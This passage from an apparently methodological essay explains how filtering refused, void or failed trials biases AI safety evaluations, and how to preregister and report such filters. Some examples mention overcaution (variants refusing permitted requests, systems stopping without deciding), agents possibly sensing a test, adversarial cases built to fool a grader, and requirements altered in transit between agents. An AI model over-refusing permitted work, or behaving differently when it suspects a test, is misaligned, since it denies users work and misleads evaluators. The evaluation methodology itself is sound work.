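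The groups are also smaller after filtering than they appear. The paper labels its group rates as leakage among engaged runs, but GPT-5.4's groups total 22 leaks in 117 scenarios, which is its rate over all trials, including the 49 scenarios it refused. If it refused at the same rate in every group, the smallest group would have only about 10 of its 18 scenarios left.

### Topping up

When a filter leaves too few trials, running more until enough pass restores the precision, especially if the new trials use new items, but it does not reduce the selection bias. To bring B from 30 kept trials to 80, an evaluator would have to start about 167 more.

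Running extra trials for each type of task until it has the planned number of answers can remove part of the bias. The cautious variant in the earlier example answered 10 of 50 sensitive tasks and all 50 plain ones. If the evaluator starts about 250 sensitive tasks to get 50 answers, the kept trials have the original half-and-half mix, and the expected misbehaviour rate is the correct 16% instead of 6.7%. This relies on the same assumption as reweighting, but it uses 50 sensitive answers instead of weighting 10 heavily.

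Deciding when to stop based on the results makes a false difference more likely. Suppose two variants are identical, and an evaluator adds trials in equal batches, tests for a difference after each batch, and stops as soon as the difference is significant. The chance of a false difference is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten, compared with 5% for a single test. Adding trials only when the first result is disappointing counts as two tests.

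Stopping when each variant reaches a set number of kept trials avoids this, since the evaluator doesn't look at how often the variants misbehaved. An evaluator who wants to test along the way can use a stricter threshold for every test. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 0.016 for each keeps the overall chance of finding a false difference at 5%.

### When to report no ranking

An evaluator should report no ranking between two variants if the 95% interval for their difference includes zero after correction for multiple comparisons, or if a plausible assumption about the removed trials would reverse the order. It is better to check before running the evaluation whether the expected number of kept trials or usable pairs is large enough to detect the difference that matters, and to drop some variants or merge some categories if it is not.

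One of Jarmak's evaluations shows how a single lucky result can produce a ranking. One configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, entirely because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the advantage on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

A and B both misbehaved in 10% of their kept trials, but this doesn't show that their true rates are equal. An interval for the difference, built from their Wilson intervals, runs from about −11 to +16 percentage points, so either variant could be much worse than the other and the comparison is unresolved. To report a tie, the evaluator would need an interval that lies entirely within the range of differences too small to matter. If that range is 5 points either way and both true rates are 10%, the evaluator needs about 760 kept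 trials per variant for an 80% chance of getting such an interval. At B's retention rate, keeping 760 trials means starting more than 2,500.

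## What to fix in advance and what to report

An interval or a bound describes one analysis and does not account for the others an evaluator could have run on the same trials. When trials are filtered, there are always several possible analyses.

Suppose an evaluator would accept a coherence cut-off of 30, 50 or 70. The evaluator could also exclude refusals, count them as safe, or drop the refused item for both variants, and could either leave out crashed runs or rerun them. That makes 3 × 3 × 2, or 18, defensible ways to compute the result. If the two variants were identical and the 18 analyses were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one analysis showed a significant difference. In practice the analyses share most of their trials, so the risk is lower. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of test statistics, it is about 15%, which is still three times the stated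 5%.

This can happen even if the evaluator doesn't run all 18. Suppose two variants each misbehave in 12 of 100 trials. The evaluator expected the newer one to be safer, so they reread its 12 bad trials and remove five as incoherent. Its rate is now 7.4% (7 of 95), against 12% for the older variant. All five removals may be correct, but the older variant's 12 bad trials probably include incoherent answers too, and nobody reread those. Psychologists call this freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", and it can skew results without any dishonesty.

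An evaluator can choose one analysis beforehand or publish all of them. *GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, does the latter. It ranks 20 models and measures how consistent the ranking stays when the topic or the model's role changes, using Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all the rankings agree. The analysis can be run in eight ways because it involves three choices with two options each: whether to keep a duplicated item, whether to drop items with fewer than five readable runs, and how to average. The paper lists results for six measures of agreement, which would account for its total of 48 specifications. The most sensitive of the six ranged only from 0.716 to 0.741, and random rankings would rarely exceed 0.37.

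The separate check on missing answers is weaker than it looks because it leaves out many from the items where selection bias is most likely. It filled each gap with the most common answer to that item, which changed W by at most 0.005. But it filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps in the English data. The other 1,140 (43%) match the 30 runs on each of 38 model-item combinations for which the model never gave a readable answer, so there was nothing to copy.

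### What to write down before the first run

A plan for a filtered comparison needs five entries:

1. The estimand, in one sentence.
2. The filter's exact wording: the phrase list or judge prompt, the version of the judge, the cut-off and what happens to a score that equals it, the order of the filters, and the number of retries.
3. Who or what applies the filter, and what they can see.
4. The smallest number of kept trials for which the evaluator will compare variants.
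5. What the evaluator will do if a variant keeps fewer.

The third entry is easy to neglect. Whoever applies the filter should not know which variant produced a response or whether the trial counted as misbehaviour. The simplest way to ensure this is to shuffle the responses, remove the model names and run the filter before the grader. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, the original prompt for the AI judges included the name of the model that wrote each response. Deleting that line moved the ratio between nationalities from 2.38 to 2.63 for one judge and from 4.96 to 4.15 for another. Those judges were scoring bias rather than filtering trials, and the disparity remained either way, but removing the names takes almost no effort.

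*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent example to follow for the last two entries. It tested how well a user's requirements survive when several AI agents share a task. One agent reads the request and writes instructions for the others, and a final agent makes the decision. The study compared instructions written as free text, in a structured form, and as a digitally signed list of requirements that a program checks against the decision. The researchers wrote the hypotheses, the rules for reading answers and the rules for launching runs before they called any model. They then recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan, which would no longer match if anyone changed a single character.

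The plan started with a pilot on separate tasks, in which the researchers checked for technical failures without looking at results. The main study could go ahead only if at most 10% of final answers overall, and at most 25% in any one condition, had the wrong format. The first pilot failed, so the researchers repaired the set-up and recorded the change. A later pilot passed, with no format failures in its final answers.

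A 25% ceiling is lenient, since one condition could lose a quarter of its answers while another loses none. Chen and colleagues limit the effect of such losses by keeping failed runs in the denominator. An evaluator who excludes failed runs would need a lower ceiling, and would need one for the main run too, because later runs may fail more often than those in the pilot.

The plan compared the checking program with an AI checker, using only runs in which the first decision broke a requirement. Because nobody could know beforehand how many such runs there would be, the plan allowed a significance test only if there were at least 60, and a plain description otherwise. Qwen3-8B produced 61 such runs, in which the program caught 48 of the bad decisions and the AI checker caught 36. gpt-oss-20b produced four, so its result is descriptive.

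The researchers chose the threshold in advance and expected to fall short of it. If they had chosen it afterwards, 61 would look suspiciously convenient. Their plan also ruled out adding samples after seeing results. The selection doesn't favour either checker, because both saw the same decisions.

Fixing a filter in advance stops an evaluator from choosing it for its result, but doesn't reduce selection bias. Excluding refusals shifts the measured rate by the same amount whether the evaluator decided to do it before the runs or after them.

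### Accounting for every trial

Medical journals expect reports of randomised studies to include the flow diagram required by the CONSORT reporting guideline, which shows how many patients were assigned to each group, how many left and why, and how many were in the final analysis. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is a table showing how many trials were started, removed for each reason, and kept, for every variant and condition. If a trial could be removed for two reasons, such as a refusal that also mentions a test, the plan should specify which reason takes priority.

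*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) comes close to this. The benchmark puts an AI agent in an invented company and gives it requests that the company's records either permit or forbid. Twelve models each attempted 375 tasks three times, for 13,500 runs. The paper reports that 26 of these runs hit a message limit and that a provider's safety filter stopped another 10, which it counts as the agent stopping.

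It excludes 174 runs as void. In each, the agent was working on a permitted request and asked the user to confirm something, but the test had no reply prepared. The fault lay in the test, so excluding these runs is reasonable. But some models ask for confirmation much more often than others, as these four show:

| Permitted requests | GPT 6 Luna | GPT 6 Astra | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
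| Runs started | 564 | 564 | 564 | 564 |
| Void | 67 | 26 | 10 | 1 |
| Kept | 497 | 538 | 554 | 563 |
| Completed | 381 | 453 | 464 | 522 |
| Kept-trials rate | 76.7% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 92.7% |
| All-trials rate | 67.6% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 92.6% |

GPT 6 Astra is 0.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on the kept-trials rate and 2 points behind on the all-trials rate. Zhao and Lin publish the counts, so a reader can also calculate the worst-case bounds, which are 80.3% to 84.9% for Astra and 82.3% to 84.0% for Grok. The ranges overlap, so the void runs alone make the order of these two models uncertain, even before allowing for sampling error. The void runs don't change how either model ranks against Claude Opus 5.5.

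A single retention figure doesn't allow such calculations. Krishnappa and colleagues give one figure for all four models, so a reader can't tell whether one model produced most of the refusals.

### How often the filter is wrong

A filter can remove a trial it should have kept, or keep one it should have removed. *Refusal Is Not Scored* measured the first error on its questions about feelings by reading all 67 responses that the filter had removed. Four of them (6%) were not refusals. Reading removed responses can't reveal refusals that a filter missed, such as those with curly apostrophes, which the original filter had kept.

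An evaluator should read a random sample of both removed and kept trials and estimate the filter's error rates separately for each variant, since a phrase list that catches one model's refusals may miss another's. Rare events need particular care because every match may be false. Zhao and Lin searched 13,326 runs for keywords suggesting that the agent suspected a test. The only match was a run in which the agent described the rows of a table as "sample/test data".

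They also measured the errors of the program that grades their runs. Separate AI agents wrote cases designed to fool it, and the researchers hid 284 of them from the agent revising the program. The final version missed 12 of the 170 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 5 of the 114 harmless ones. Such cases help find faults, but as Zhao and Lin point out, the program's error rates on them don't apply to ordinary runs.

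### Two rates side by side

*Refusal Is Not Scored* recommends that audits of bias report both the refusal rate for each group of people and the bias among the remaining answers. It argues that the denominator of a bias rate is unknown unless the audit also gives the refusal rate before filtering.

Partial refusals and outright refusals need separate columns. In that study, answers that opened with a disclaimer about being an AI were mostly about Americans, while outright refusals mostly involved North Koreans, so combining them would hide part of both patterns.

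The same format works for safety tests. Chen and colleagues report good decisions, bad decisions and runs without a decision separately, so that a system can't appear safe merely by stopping. Converted to counts, three of their conditions for Qwen3-8B look like this:

| Outcome of 48 runs | Structured form, no attack | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, requirement altered on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
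| Decision met every requirement | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Decision broke a requirement | 27 | 7 | 0 |
| System stopped without a decision | 0 | 19 | 47 |
| Technical failure | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without an attack, the signed list reduces bad decisions from 27 to 7 and leaves the number of good ones unchanged. The improvement is smaller among runs that reached a decision, where the rate of bad decisions falls from 56% to 25%. In the last column, the rate is 0% because the system detected the altered requirement and did nothing. Readers can use the table to judge whether that is a success, which depends on how much the user needed the work done.

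### Cost, clutter and surprises

The counts are usually in the logs already, so most of the extra work is writing the plan and reading perhaps a hundred transcripts per variant. A plan also helps if money or time runs out. Chen and colleagues listed smaller versions of their study in advance and planned to choose among them based on the pilot's speed, so that the pilot and main runs would fit into 20 hours. Running out of time then didn't force them to choose which conditions to drop after seeing the results.

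Detailed reporting of removed trials can clutter a paper, and one sentence is enough when the share removed is far smaller than any gap of interest. Zhao and Lin devote two tables to the 10 runs stopped by safety filters, although leaving them out changes no model's safety score by more than about 0.1 points. That space would be much better used to report on the 174 void runs.

Some transcripts are unsafe to release because they contain working attacks or dangerous instructions. Releasing others would let future models train on the test. The evaluator can still publish one row per trial with the item's code, the variant, the condition, the reason for removal and the outcome, but no text. These rows are enough to recompute every rate and bound, and an outside reviewer can check a sample of the transcripts in confidence. *GYROval* publishes its questions but not the label of each run, so outsiders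 can't rerun the 48 specifications.

The hardest case is an exclusion that nobody could have foreseen, such as one for a new way of cheating. If the plan forbade it, the evaluator would have to publish a number they know to be wrong. It is better to allow late exclusions, provided the evaluator writes the rule down before applying it, applies it to every variant, and reports the result with and without it.

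Both teams had to make late changes. Chen and colleagues list eleven amendments. They wrote eight of them after they knew the results for Qwen3-8B, but each before the runs or analysis it governed. Because the amendments are dated, readers can give the original tests on Qwen3-8B more weight than the later additions. Zhao and Lin improved their grading program after the runs and published the scores from both versions. The new version lowered some models' safety scores by up to 2.3 points but did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

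### A report on variants A and B

For the invented comparison of A and B, the plan could read as follows:

- Estimands: how often each variant misbehaves when it engages with a request, and how often a request ends in misbehaviour.
- Filter: remove a trial if the response declines the request and does none of it. Keep an answer that follows a disclaimer. No retries.
- Applied by: an AI judge with a fixed prompt and no variant names, before anyone grades misbehaviour.
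- Smallest sample: 70 kept trials per variant, about enough to detect a difference between 10% and 30%.
- If either variant keeps fewer: give the figures for kept trials without a ranking, and add no trials.

The results then fit into one table, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials started | 100 | 100 |
| Removed as refusals | 20 | 70 |
| Removed for other reasons | 0 | 0 |
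| Kept | 80 | 30 |
| Refusal rate | 20% (13% to 29%) | 70% (60% to 78%) |
| Misbehaviour, kept-trials rate | 10% (5.2% to 18.5%) | 10% (3.5% to 25.6%) |
| Misbehaviour, all-trials rate | 8% (4.1% to 15.0%) | 3% (1.0% to 8.5%) |
| Worst-case bounds, had the variant engaged with every request | 8% to 28% | 3% to 73% |
| Removed trials reread, and wrongly removed | 20, of which 0 | 30, of which 1 |
| Kept trials reread, and missed refusals | 30, of which 0 | 30, of which 0 |
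| Transcripts of removed trials | All released | All released |

The text under the table can be short. B refuses 50 percentage points more often than A (interval 37 to 60). Only 30 of B's trials remained after filtering, fewer than the planned 70, so the report does not rank the variants on how they behave once they engage. Requests ended in misbehaviour 5 points less often with B than with A, but the interval runs from 12 points less to 2 points more, so the report does not rank them on this either.
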